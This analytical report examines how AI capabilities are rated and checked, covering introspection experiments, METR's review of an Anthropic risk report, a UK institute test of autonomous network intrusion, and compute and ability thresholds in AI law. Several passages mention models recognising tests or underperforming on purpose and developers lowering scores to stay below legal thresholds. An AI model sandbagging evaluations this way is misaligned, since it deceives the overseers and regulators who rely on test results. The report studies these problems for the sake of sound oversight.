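Prompts and answer formats also affect the results. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, more critical prompts reduced the agents' overconfidence but did not eliminate it. On LifeEval, GPT-4o gave only rounded confidence figures, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rounded 18% of them. On one of Servajean and Servajean's tasks, Mistral used essentially two of the five confidence levels. A rater would have to test several prompts and formats and report how much the results varied.

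### Reports about internal states

A model may describe its thoughts convincingly because its training data contains many such descriptions. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether a model's reports depend on what is happening inside it by changing the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude models and asking them whether they detected the change.

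To get a pattern associated with a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded a model's activity when the prompt asked about that word and subtracted its average activity for other words. Lindsey then added the pattern to the model's activity while asking the model whether it detected an "injected thought". A response counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before naming the word, because after naming it, the model could have noticed the word in its own output.

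With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials and raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The same injections did not make it answer yes to unrelated questions, so they were not simply making it more agreeable. But the prompt in these trials explained that someone might inject a thought. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had recognised the injection.

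Lindsey counts a model's report of its internal state as introspection only if the report is accurate, depends on that state, and is not inferred from the model's own output. The model must also represent the state as its own, because injecting the concept "love" might otherwise just make it say the word. Lindsey has only indirect evidence that models meet this last requirement.

Later experiments suggest that the ability may be crude. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that large open models could detect that something was odd without reliably identifying the injected concept. They often guessed common, concrete words such as "apple".

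*Latent Introspection* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which researchers inject a concept early in a conversation and stop injecting it before they ask the model about it. The text is identical with and without the injection, so it gives the model no clues. The paper reports that injected concepts shifted the models' answers by an average of 21.1 percentage points, compared with 0.24 points for random noise of the same strength. Noise alone therefore can't explain the effect, but a general sense that something was unusual might still account for part of it.

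A success rate of 20% under ideal conditions is far from the "consistent and reliable" performance that the OECD requires. It also can't be compared with a human score, because researchers can't inject a chosen concept into a person's mind. These experiments can show whether a model has some access to its internal states, but not how close that access is to human introspection.

### Whether the construct carries over from people to AI

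The case for applying the term "metacognition" to AI is that models do some of what it describes. Their confidence contains information about their accuracy, and they can use that confidence to make decisions. If a rating describes only what a system can do, it doesn't matter that the system does it differently from a person. People also use rules of thumb to judge what they know, so relying on surface cues doesn't automatically disqualify a model.

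The argument against is that the word "metacognition" implies more than this, as Freiesleben observes of "reasoning". A model that "knows what it knows" should recognise its own particular weaknesses, including on new topics. Moran and Whiting found little sign of this, and the models that Yax and colleagues trained relied on consistency on unfamiliar topics. Different models also did well in Ackerman's two games, so doing well on one kind of metacognitive test may be weak evidence of how a model will do on another.

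Psychologists distinguish monitoring from control in people too, so separate skills do not by themselves show that the concept fails for AI. A better test would give people and many AI models the same tasks, as Burnell and colleagues recommend for every ability. If discrimination in one subject predicted discrimination in others, and also predicted good decisions about when to delegate, the results would support a general ability. The evidence would be stronger if these relationships were similar in people and held among equally accurate models. If they disappeared after adjusting for accuracy and surface cues, there would be little reason to rate metacognition as one ability.

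Another useful test would compare models that are equally accurate overall but have different strengths, such as law and chemistry. If each model's confidence predicted its own mistakes better than the other model's confidence did, that would be evidence of real self-knowledge. Moran and Whiting's results are evidence against such self-knowledge, but the newest models they tested included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the leading systems of late 2026 may do better. However, Barkan and colleagues found that newer and larger models generally did not discriminate better, although Claude models did show this trend.

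For now, the evidence supports rating calibration, discrimination and control separately on specified tasks better than it supports the OECD's single level. Separate ratings would also be more useful to someone choosing an AI agent. A company that wants an agent to stop and ask before making an irreversible payment needs to know how often the agent does so when it is likely to be wrong, which the company can't learn from a rating of "level 2 for metacognition".

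## How ratings that developers give their own systems are checked

A company choosing an AI agent, or a regulator deciding whether a legal duty applies to it, often has only the developer's own test results to go on. The developer may profit from a rating that is too high or too low, because high ratings attract customers and investors, while low ones save money if a law requires audits or extra safeguards at or above a certain level. The same company can want to advertise a high rating and report a low one to the regulator.

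A developer can shift a rating without lying, because it chooses the tools, prompts and amount of effort used in a test. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a task each time it tries. If the attempts are independent, it has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of solving the task at least once in five attempts. The developer could honestly report either figure. Letting the model use a calculator, or rewriting a confusing prompt, can make a similar difference. A model may also recognise a test or underperform in it, in which case even a scrupulous developer will get the rating wrong.

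In *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most capable models, recommends that developers prompt the models they compare in the same way, repeat tests with varied prompts, and find out whether a model scored low because it lacked the ability or because it refused to answer. It also recommends separating the staff who test a model from the staff who build it, although both groups still work for the same company.

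The Forum also describes how a developer can clear a new model with much less testing, by showing that it scores consistently lower than an older model already judged safe enough to release. But if the developer underrated the older model, the mistake carries over to the new one.

### What outsiders can detect

Suppose a law imposes a duty on the developer of any model that solves at least half of a set of 200 tasks, and a developer reports that its model solved 88, or 44%.

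The weakest check is to read the developer's account of its methods. A reader might learn that the model had one attempt at each task and no tools, and conclude that it could probably do better. But readers can't see what the account leaves out, and they can only guess how much better the model would do with more attempts and tools.

If the developer releases the result of every task, outsiders can recalculate the score. They might find that the model refused to attempt 24 of the 112 tasks it failed. Without those tasks, the score is 88 ÷ 176, exactly 50%, and the duty applies, unless the law counts refusals as failures. ErnestScribbler's recalculation of METR's time horizons was a check of this kind. Such checks can reveal counting errors and choices that favour one result, but not how the model would have done with a better prompt.

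To check whether a developer's rating understates what a model can do, someone else has to run the model. If outsiders give it tools and several attempts and it solves 61% of the tasks, well above the developer's result, the developer's set-up was holding it back. A smaller difference would prove little, because with 200 tasks chance alone can make two honest results differ by almost 10 percentage points. Outsiders usually have less time with a model than its developer and know less about how to get good work out of it. They also have to trust that the version they receive is the one the developer sells.

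Repeating a test on the same public tasks repeats some of its flaws. If the answers were in the training data, the model will do well again. Secret tasks avoid this. They can also reveal whether a developer has trained a model to do badly on the known tasks, because the model would do much better on new ones of equal difficulty. But nobody outside the testing body can judge whether secret tasks are any good, and the tasks may not stay secret, since a model that runs on its developer's computers receives the questions there.

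An auditor with a legal right to see the developer's records can look for results that the developer withheld. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of solving each task. If the developer ran the test five times and reported only the lowest score, it would on average report about 46% and escape the duty. An outside repeat would probably give a result close to 50%, and chance could explain the difference. The records would show all five runs. But an auditor who only compares those records with the developer's own procedures may not notice that the procedures are poor, so the strongest check combines access to records with new tests.

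### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In 2026, METR carried out a check that fell between a recalculation and an audit. That February, Anthropic had published a risk report arguing that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the argument depended on the claim that the model could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy to settle this, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

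The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who put the chance at 1% therefore had to give the same answer as someone who put it at 45%, and that difference matters a great deal when the risk is a possible catastrophe.

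Five of the 16 participants first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was 15 answers below 50% and one missing answer.

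METR worried that staff might feel pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation, though it had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, and saw only summaries of the exchanges. Even without pressure, following up on only the high answers can bias a survey. Suppose three of the five people who gave high answers had misread the question and should have given low ones, and three of the 11 who gave low answers had made the opposite mistake. Correcting all six mistakes would leave five high answers, but correcting only the mistaken high answers would leave two.

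The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its title named the safety level that Anthropic hoped to rule out, and the label above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that staff can judge such things accurately. In its 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

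METR's other main objection was that AI unable to replace a researcher entirely could still pose a risk. It might run all the experiments while people chose the direction, which could speed up AI progress dramatically, and even a perfect survey would not have ruled this out. Anthropic also treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as biology. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an argument for it.

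METR agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show it. METR relied instead on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. The rating was probably right, so checking only its accuracy would have missed the weakness in Anthropic's evidence. The same kind of survey could give the wrong answer for a stronger model.

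METR also prepared an updated version of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the statement about the missing answer. METR recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an option such as "less than 1%".

METR's review had limits. Anthropic chose what to share and, under its agreement with METR, could have vetoed publication, though it requested no redactions. METR received the supporting material on 6 March and published its findings on 8 May. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. Later risk reports are not guaranteed an outside review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, can request one for each report, but Zvi Mowshowitz notes in his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August 2026 edition.

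### The UK institute's test of OpenAI's models

OpenAI rates its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the highest rating is "Critical". A model qualifies if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and turn them into working attacks. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

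The "Critical" rating measures danger, not equivalence to humans. Its definition doesn't include how many people could do what the model does, and a model could play chess better than anyone alive without coming near "Critical". A model rated "Critical" might still judge its own knowledge badly, and nobody could convert the rating into an OECD level for problem solving. Anthropic's threshold is also a danger rating. It uses a human job only to mark the point at which the company expects a particular risk to begin.

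OpenAI first said it could not rule out "Critical" for its upcoming model Astra. In November 2026, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), OpenAI said both of its GPT-6.2 models met the "Critical" threshold. On 1 December, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, published results that support this rating for GPT-6.2 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra.

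The institute had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulation of the computer network of a company that does sensitive research. In earlier simulations it had deliberately left a weak route for models to find, but it planted none in Zero Energy, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The only instruction a model received was to gain control of the network's research section.

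GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes out of twelve are strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra usually succeeds on this network, because a model with a true success rate below about 78% would have less than a 5% chance of a perfect record. But repeating the test on one network can't show how the models would do on others.

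Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists many limits that the institute reported. Testers had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users. It had automatic protection but no security staff to notice and respond to an intruder. One of the main Windows defences against stolen credentials was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. A faulty router setting also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the computers on the network's edge.

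Two of these limits make the test match OpenAI's definition less closely. The missing defence makes the target less "hardened", and the router error removed part of an attack meant to run from start to finish. Both models still began without login details and had to invent their own methods, so the result supports the rating, but a test without these faults would support it better. The institute plans separate tests from outside and inside the network in its next version. It also regards its results as a minimum, since more money or better software around the model could improve them.

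In another outside test, the security company Irregular tried GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware, with more mixed results. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the "Elite" ones. This doesn't contradict the UK result, because finding flaws in real products is closer to the other part of OpenAI's definition, and a model needs to meet only one part. The model did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, which suggests that Irregular's labels are an imperfect guide to how difficult challenges are for AI.

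The UK institute tested the models with their safeguards off, so it did not check OpenAI's claims about those safeguards. SecurityWeek reports that in OpenAI's own testing, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's rules required additional safeguards before release, so public safety depends on the refusal rate as well as on the rating.

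High danger ratings are also much easier to confirm than low ones. A single successful attack shows that a model is capable of it, but failures may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. The institute acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompts. If a high rating brings legal duties, low ratings will most need checking, but outside tests provide the weakest evidence for them.

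### Who has to check what

METR and the UK institute both depended on developers' cooperation. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, makes some disclosure compulsory for large developers of the most powerful models. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a new model, summarise their risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must also give state officials summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law forbids materially false statements about these risks and protects employees who report dangers, but it does not require an outside audit.

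*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace by Scott Singer and colleagues, describes the reasoning behind the law. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own tests and disclose the evidence, and government bodies then verify their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Singer and colleagues see the law as a first step that will produce evidence for later policy, and say that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. Until it does, the state will take more of the companies' claims on trust than it verifies. A published summary allows only the weakest outside checks, and whistleblower protections help only if an employee knows that something is wrong and speaks up.

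Developers of general-purpose AI models can sign the EU's Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories whose models pose systemic risk commit to having qualified independent evaluators test those models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a suitable evaluator. They also commit to testing a model with at least as much skill and effort as likely misusers would, which makes it harder for a developer to get a low score by testing weakly. They report their methods and results to the EU's AI Office, and the AI Act lets the European Commission run its own evaluations.

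The *FRONTIER Act*, a US bill that Representative Jay Obernolte put forward in July 2026, would require two kinds of outside check. For one of them, large developers would hire an auditor every year to determine whether they had followed their own risk framework. The auditor would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems. Neither side could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The audit could uncover hidden test runs, but a developer could pass by following a lax framework.

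The largest developers would also need a verifier licensed by the Department of Commerce to judge whether the framework and the safeguards were adequate. The verifier would report at least every six months, and within seven days if it found that an earlier favourable conclusion no longer held. It would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not veto it, whereas Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review. The department could order further assessments at any time, for instance to reproduce a finding. Developers who broke these rules would face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation.

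The developer would still choose its verifier, which gives verifiers a commercial reason to be lenient. The bill's rules on conflicts of interest and a yearly government study of the market for verifiers are meant to counter this. The department could also withdraw a verifier's licence if models it had verified proved inadequately safe, unless the verifier had pointed out the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. But the bill would protect verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed, so the threat of losing the licence would have to be the main deterrent to leniency.

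Developers can also hire outside auditors when no law requires it. Auditors can check self-assessed ratings more thoroughly if they can see raw test results and run their own tests.

### The driving automation ladder

Carmakers have been classifying their own products by level for more than a decade. The engineering organisation SAE International first published its standard, J3016, in 2014. The levels describe how a car and its driver share the work of driving.

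| Level | What the system does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or intervenes briefly | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Do the rest of the driving and supervise |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Supervise at all times |
| 3 | Drives under certain conditions | Take over when the system asks |
| 4 | Drives under certain conditions and can stop safely by itself | Nothing while the system is driving |
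| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | Nothing |

The levels are ordered, but according to the standard, a higher level is not necessarily better or more sophisticated. The level depends on what the maker designed the system to do, not on how well it drives. A Level 2 system that drove a thousand miles without a mistake would still be Level 2 if its maker designed it for a driver to supervise. This makes the level hard for outsiders to check, because a road test cannot prove what the maker intended.

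In California, a company's legal duties depended on the automation level assigned to its cars. The state's rules treated only Levels 3 to 5 as autonomous. Companies that wanted to test such cars on public roads needed a permit and had to report collisions and how often their test drivers took over from the system.

In late 2020, Tesla began letting some customers try a feature that steered their cars through city streets, part of a package sold as "Full Self-Driving". Its lawyers told California's Department of Motor Vehicles that the feature was Level 2, because the driver had to supervise it constantly and it could not be relied on to handle road debris, emergency vehicles, construction zones and the like. They expected the finished version to be Level 2 as well. Because of this rating, Tesla didn't have to file the reports that companies testing autonomous cars did.

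Tesla described its cars differently to the public. Early in 2021, its chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted that they would drive themselves more reliably than a person by the end of the year. According to the department's notes of a meeting that March, a Tesla engineering director said that Musk's claims did not match engineering reality. Tesla had a commercial reason to make its technology sound advanced, but it also had a regulatory reason to call it driver assistance.

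The department at first accepted the classification. In January 2022, after videos showed the feature making dangerous mistakes, it told Tesla it was reconsidering. But the case it brought that July was about advertising. In December 2025 it adopted a judge's finding that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" had misled customers, and gave Tesla time to correct this or have its licence to sell cars suspended for 30 days. Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing in California, and in February 2026 the department announced that it would not suspend the licence.

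Tesla may well have classified its system correctly under the standard. But a duty to report on safety depended on who was legally responsible for driving, while the danger also depended on how the car performed and whether people paid attention. An AI law would have the same weakness if it let a developer avoid duties by declaring that a person will always supervise its model. Outsiders can at least test a measured ability level.

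Since 2021, American federal regulators have required companies to report certain crashes involving Level 2 driving systems as well as more automated ones. The classification therefore matters less, because a company can no longer keep these crashes out of the government's records by calling its system Level 2. AI laws could likewise require developers to submit basic test results for models rated below a threshold, so that regulators could notice ratings that were too low.

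## What happens when a rating becomes a legal threshold

No law in force appears to impose duties based on an AI system's level on a human-equivalence scale. The main AI laws use the amount of computation used to train a model as their first criterion and give less weight to measured capability.

### What the law uses now

Article 51 of the EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose AI model as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", and this classification brings extra duties for the developer. The Act defines these capabilities as at least equal to those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models, so the comparison needs no human baseline. Article 51 calls for evaluating them with technical tools such as benchmarks, but it doesn't name a benchmark or a score. Instead, it presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations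 (single calculations, such as one multiplication).

The European Commission uses a lower figure, 10^23 operations, as a sign that a model is general-purpose at all, provided it can produce language or turn text into images or video. Neither figure is absolute. For example, a model may exceed 10^23 operations without being general-purpose, or be general-purpose with fewer.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or of learning that its model will pass it. The developer can then argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but the extra duties apply until the Commission agrees. Safeguards generally don't help the developer's case, because the Commission considers what the model could do without them. Evidence about capability therefore already matters in EU law, but developers will mostly use it to escape the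 extra duties, which low test scores help them do.

The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 as posing systemic risk. The criteria, listed in the EU AI Act's *Annex XIII*, include evaluations of the model's capabilities, its number of users and its access to tools. Under *Article 52*, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, and the Commission must ensure that an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk is public. As of December 2026, there is no sign of such a list, or of a designation based on capability.

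The European Commission began enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, some of them about safety and outside evaluations.

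California's Senate Bill 53 sets its threshold ten times higher. It defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. A "large frontier developer" must also have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

The California Department of Technology must recommend every year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change these definitions. The law requires it to consider whether developers can know before training that the rules will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A capability rating does badly on the first two, because nobody can test a model before it is trained and proper testing is complicated. It may do better on the third, because outsiders can test a released model but can't watch its training.

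### Using ability levels to define a general-purpose model

Between September 2024 and June 2025, the Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's science service, had outside experts study how to apply these rules. Two of the resulting studies, which do not represent the Commission's position, propose measuring capability directly.

Burden and colleagues propose a test for whether a model is general-purpose. It uses the model's ADeLe levels in four areas: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. A model's level in an area is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. They recommend first converting the levels to a human-normed scale, but they tested possible thresholds on the unconverted levels of 15 models. The table uses the arithmetic mean of each model's levels.

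| Threshold | Number that pass | Models that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 8 | o1, o1-mini, GPT-4o, two Llama models, three distilled DeepSeek models |
| 4.0 | 4 | o1, o1-mini, two distilled DeepSeek models |
| 4.5 | 1 | o1 |

At a threshold of 4.0, a DeepSeek model with only 14 billion parameters passes with an average of 4.13, while GPT-4o fails with 3.90. DeepSeek distilled the small model, meaning that it trained the model on answers from a much larger one. Burden and colleagues cite GPT-4o as a model that a threshold of 4.0 captures, which contradicts their own table of averages. A legislator who chose 4.0 based on that example would fail to cover GPT-4o.

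The choice of areas helps explain this result, because none of the four covers knowledge, the main strength of large models. The proposed test therefore favours small reasoning models, and adding knowledge might put GPT-4o back ahead. Burden and colleagues accept that other choices would be defensible.

A threshold of 4.0 also fits badly with the AI Act. Under Recital 98, part of the Act's explanatory text, a model counts as general if it has at least a billion parameters and its developer trained it in the usual way on a large amount of data. Llama-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters but averages only 3.73. Burden and colleagues think 4.0 matches what experts intuitively regard as truly general-purpose, but the Act seems meant to cover a much broader category.

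### Averages and pass marks

A regulator also has to decide how to combine the four levels. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the fourth root. The harmonic mean divides four by the sum of their reciprocals. Both penalise a weak area more than the arithmetic mean does. A regulator could instead set a pass mark for each area and require a model to reach it in three or all four areas. The table applies these rules to three invented models, with a threshold of 4.0.

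| Levels in the four areas | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | At least 4.0 in three areas? | At least 4.0 in all four? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 1 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 2.5 | Yes | No |
| 4, 4, 4, 3.6 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 | Yes | No |
| 3.9, 3.9, 3.9, 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 | No | No |

The 15 real models had fairly even profiles, so the type of average made no difference at thresholds of 3.5, 4.0 or 4.5. It would matter at 4.1, where the 14-billion-parameter model is above the threshold on the arithmetic mean (4.13) but below it on the harmonic mean (4.09). Burden and colleagues suggest the arithmetic mean is a reasonable choice because it is simple and gives almost the same results.

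Unlike averages, pass marks do not depend on equal steps between levels. Burden and colleagues suggest requiring a pass in three of the four areas, because even the best models have an occasional blind spot. When they varied the required number of areas, the status of several models changed.

Measurement error can cause a rule that requires a pass in every area to miss a model that meets the threshold. Suppose the pass mark is 4, a model's true level is 4.05 in each of four areas, and each measurement has an independent standard error of 0.15. Errors in different areas partly cancel when averaged, so the arithmetic mean has a standard error of 0.075. The model would pass on the mean about 75% of the time, in at least three areas 53% of the time, and in all four 16% of the time.

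### A score based on several benchmarks

The other study, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), concerns the higher legal category, models with systemic risk. It combines a model's benchmark results into one score and compares it with the score of a reference model that the regulator chooses.

Their example uses 33 models and four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (questions on many academic subjects), GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science), the hardest level of MATH (competition problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). A statistical method called principal component analysis finds the weighted sum on which the models differ most. With each result written as a fraction, it gives

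score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

The four weights are almost equal once they are adjusted for how widely results vary on each benchmark. The score accounts for 69% of the variation in the results, so it leaves out some real differences between the models' strengths.

Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o, which scored 0.99, as the reference model. Nine of the 33 models reached the threshold, including GPT-4o. Mistral Large missed it with a score of 0.94, but would have reached it with a gain of 1.6 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, or about three of the benchmark's 198 questions.

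The ranking as a whole was fairly stable. When Hobbhahn and colleagues added random errors with a standard deviation of five percentage points to the benchmark results, the new ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.91 with the old one. Kendall's tau compares the order of every pair of models, so with 33 models, a value of 0.91 means only about 23 of the 528 pairs changed order. But a legal threshold depends on a few particular comparisons, and errors of that size could easily reverse the order of Mistral Large and GPT-4o.

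The most serious mistake in the example came from the test set-up. DeepSeek-R1 finished third from bottom because it kept reaching the output length limit before submitting an answer. A regulator who accepted the score would have exempted one of the strongest reasoning models of early 2025. Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, also has an implausible score of 73% on the hardest MATH problems, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. Hobbhahn and colleagues filled in some missing results with statistical estimates, and the 73% may be one of them. They describe the table as a proof of concept with known failures.

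Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest testing in stages to save the developers of weak models money. A model that scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro, for example, would need no further tests. But a single wrong score could then end the process too early. DeepSeek-R1 scored 50% on MMLU-Pro in the faulty test, so it would have been exempt at the first stage. Spot checks on exempt models could catch such errors.

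Hobbhahn and colleagues would update the benchmarks and threshold every six months, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. A model could then lose its systemic-risk status without changing, because competitors had released better ones. That makes sense if the law aims to focus on a small group of leading developers, but less so if the concern is that a model could help someone build a weapon, since the old model remains just as useful for that purpose after a better one is released. The risk might still fall if governments and companies had used the time to prepare defences, but a new ranking of models can't show whether they did.

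The definition of a general-purpose model, by contrast, refers to doing a wide range of tasks competently, which does not depend on what other models can do. Burden and colleagues nevertheless recommend recalibrating their threshold as new models appear. If regulators raised it only because models had improved, they would turn a fixed standard of competence into another comparison with the best models.

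### How often a threshold gets it wrong

Suppose a duty applies to models at level 4.0 or above, and a model's true level is 3.9. If its measured level has a standard error of 0.15, the threshold is 0.1 ÷ 0.15 = 0.67 standard errors above the true level, so about 25% of tests would wrongly put the model at 4.0 or above. A model whose true level is 4.1 would wrongly fall below 4.0 just as often. Burden and colleagues don't give standard errors for their averages, but if 0.15 is about right, it is uncertain from their results whether GPT-4o is above or below 4.0.

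A regulator may consider one of these mistakes worse than the other. Suppose missing a model that should have the duty costs nine times as much as imposing the duty on one that shouldn't. Let p be the probability, given the test result, that the model's true level is at least 4.0. Exempting the model then has an expected cost of 9p, and imposing the duty has an expected cost of 1 − p. The regulator should impose the duty when

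9p > 1 − p

which means whenever p is above 10%. If all true levels were equally likely before the test (a "flat prior"), p reaches 10% when the measured level is 1.28 standard errors below 4.0:

4.0 − 1.28 × 0.15 ≈ 3.81

The regulator should therefore apply the duty to any model that measures 3.81 or higher, even though the legal standard is still a true level of 4.0.

| Cut-off for measured levels | Chance of wrongly including a model at 3.9 | Chance of wrongly exempting a model at 4.1 |
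|---|---|---|
| 4.00 | 25% | 25% |
| 3.81 | 73% | 3% |

The lower cut-off covers almost all the models at 4.1, but also most of those at 3.9. In the study by Burden and colleagues, it would include GPT-4o and still exclude Llama-3.1-405B. Legislators would have to decide whether this trade-off is worthwhile, because the nine-to-one ratio reflects a judgement about harm and expense that can't be made from test results.

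The best cut-off also depends on the assumption of a flat prior. If most models are much weaker than 4.0, a measured level of 3.85 is more likely to come from a weaker model that scored too high than from a stronger one that scored too low. If true levels instead follow a bell curve with an average of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the best cut-off is about 3.89.

Repeating the test can reduce random error. Averaging four independent tests would lower the standard error to 0.075 and the chance of wrongly including the model at 3.9 from 25% to 9%. But repetition does not correct an error that affects every test in the same way, such as the output limit that ruined DeepSeek-R1's results.

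A regulator could also put the threshold where there are few models. None of the 15 models in the study by Burden and colleagues had an average between 2.85 and 3.63, so thresholds of 3.0, 3.25 and 3.5 would all select the same eight models. With a threshold of 3.25 and a standard error of 0.15, each of the two nearest models would have less than a 1% chance of landing on the wrong side. But new models would soon fill the gap, and a gap is not by itself a reason for duties to start there.

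### How developers might stay below the line

Hobbhahn and colleagues think reputation would discourage developers from deliberately lowering their models' results to avoid a duty, because customers also look at benchmark scores. Reputation deters less if customers and regulators see different results. They also propose banning developers from training on the test questions, and replacing a developer's result with the regulator's if the regulator gets a much better one using the same methods.

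The rule for combining levels affects how easy this is. Under the three-of-four rule, a model with levels of 4, 4, 4 and 3.6 could escape the threshold by dropping from 4 to 3.9 in one area. The same drop would lower an average by only 0.025, which would matter only if the average was already that close to the threshold.

Averages that penalise weaknesses have the opposite problem, because they make it easier for a developer to escape the threshold by weakening a single ability. Burden and colleagues suggest two such averages, the geometric or harmonic mean, for regulators who want to be cautious about calling a model general-purpose. If a model were at level 4.4 in all four areas and its developer deliberately reduced one to 2.9, its arithmetic mean would be 4.03, still above a threshold of 4.0, but its harmonic mean would be 3.90, below the threshold.

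If many developers made their models underperform deliberately, it might show up in the pattern of results. If ten models scored between 3.9 and 4.0 and only two between 4.0 and 4.1, a regulator would have good reason to retest the ten. The clustering wouldn't prove that any particular developer had cheated, since some might have stopped improving their models just short of the threshold. In that case the law would have changed what companies build, and whether the change was good would depend on whether the missing ability was dangerous or merely useful.

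Developers can also avoid compute thresholds, for example by distilling a large model into a small one. When a developer trains a model on text from another model, and that text isn't publicly accessible, the Commission counts the computation used to generate the text but not the computation used to train the other model.

A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as 6 × parameters × tokens, where tokens are the short pieces of text a model learns from. By this rule, a model with 14 billion parameters would need about 120 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 operations, and one with 405 billion would need only about 4 trillion. DeepSeek's distilled 14-billion-parameter model did better than Llama-3.1-405B in the four areas that Burden and colleagues chose, so computation can be a very poor guide to the ability of distilled models.

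### Sudden jumps in duties

A developer's incentive to stay below a threshold depends on how much its obligations change there. In the EU, the developer of a model with systemic risk must test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. An open-source developer also loses its exemptions from some documentation duties. If the threshold were level 4, the developers of two models measured at 3.99 and 4.01 could have very different obligations, although the difference is too small to show which model is more capable.

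Duties could instead begin in stages. Developers might have to report test results from level 3.5, allow outside evaluation from level 4.0 and meet stricter security rules from level 4.5. Each rating mistake would then have smaller consequences, and a developer would gain less by staying just below a threshold. But more models would be close to a threshold, so the regulator would have more borderline cases to settle.

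California reduces the jump in duties at the threshold by reserving some of them for large companies, as measured by revenue. This protects start-ups from rules they can't afford, but revenue doesn't measure a model's capabilities, so a start-up with little revenue would be exempt from those duties even if its model were dangerous.

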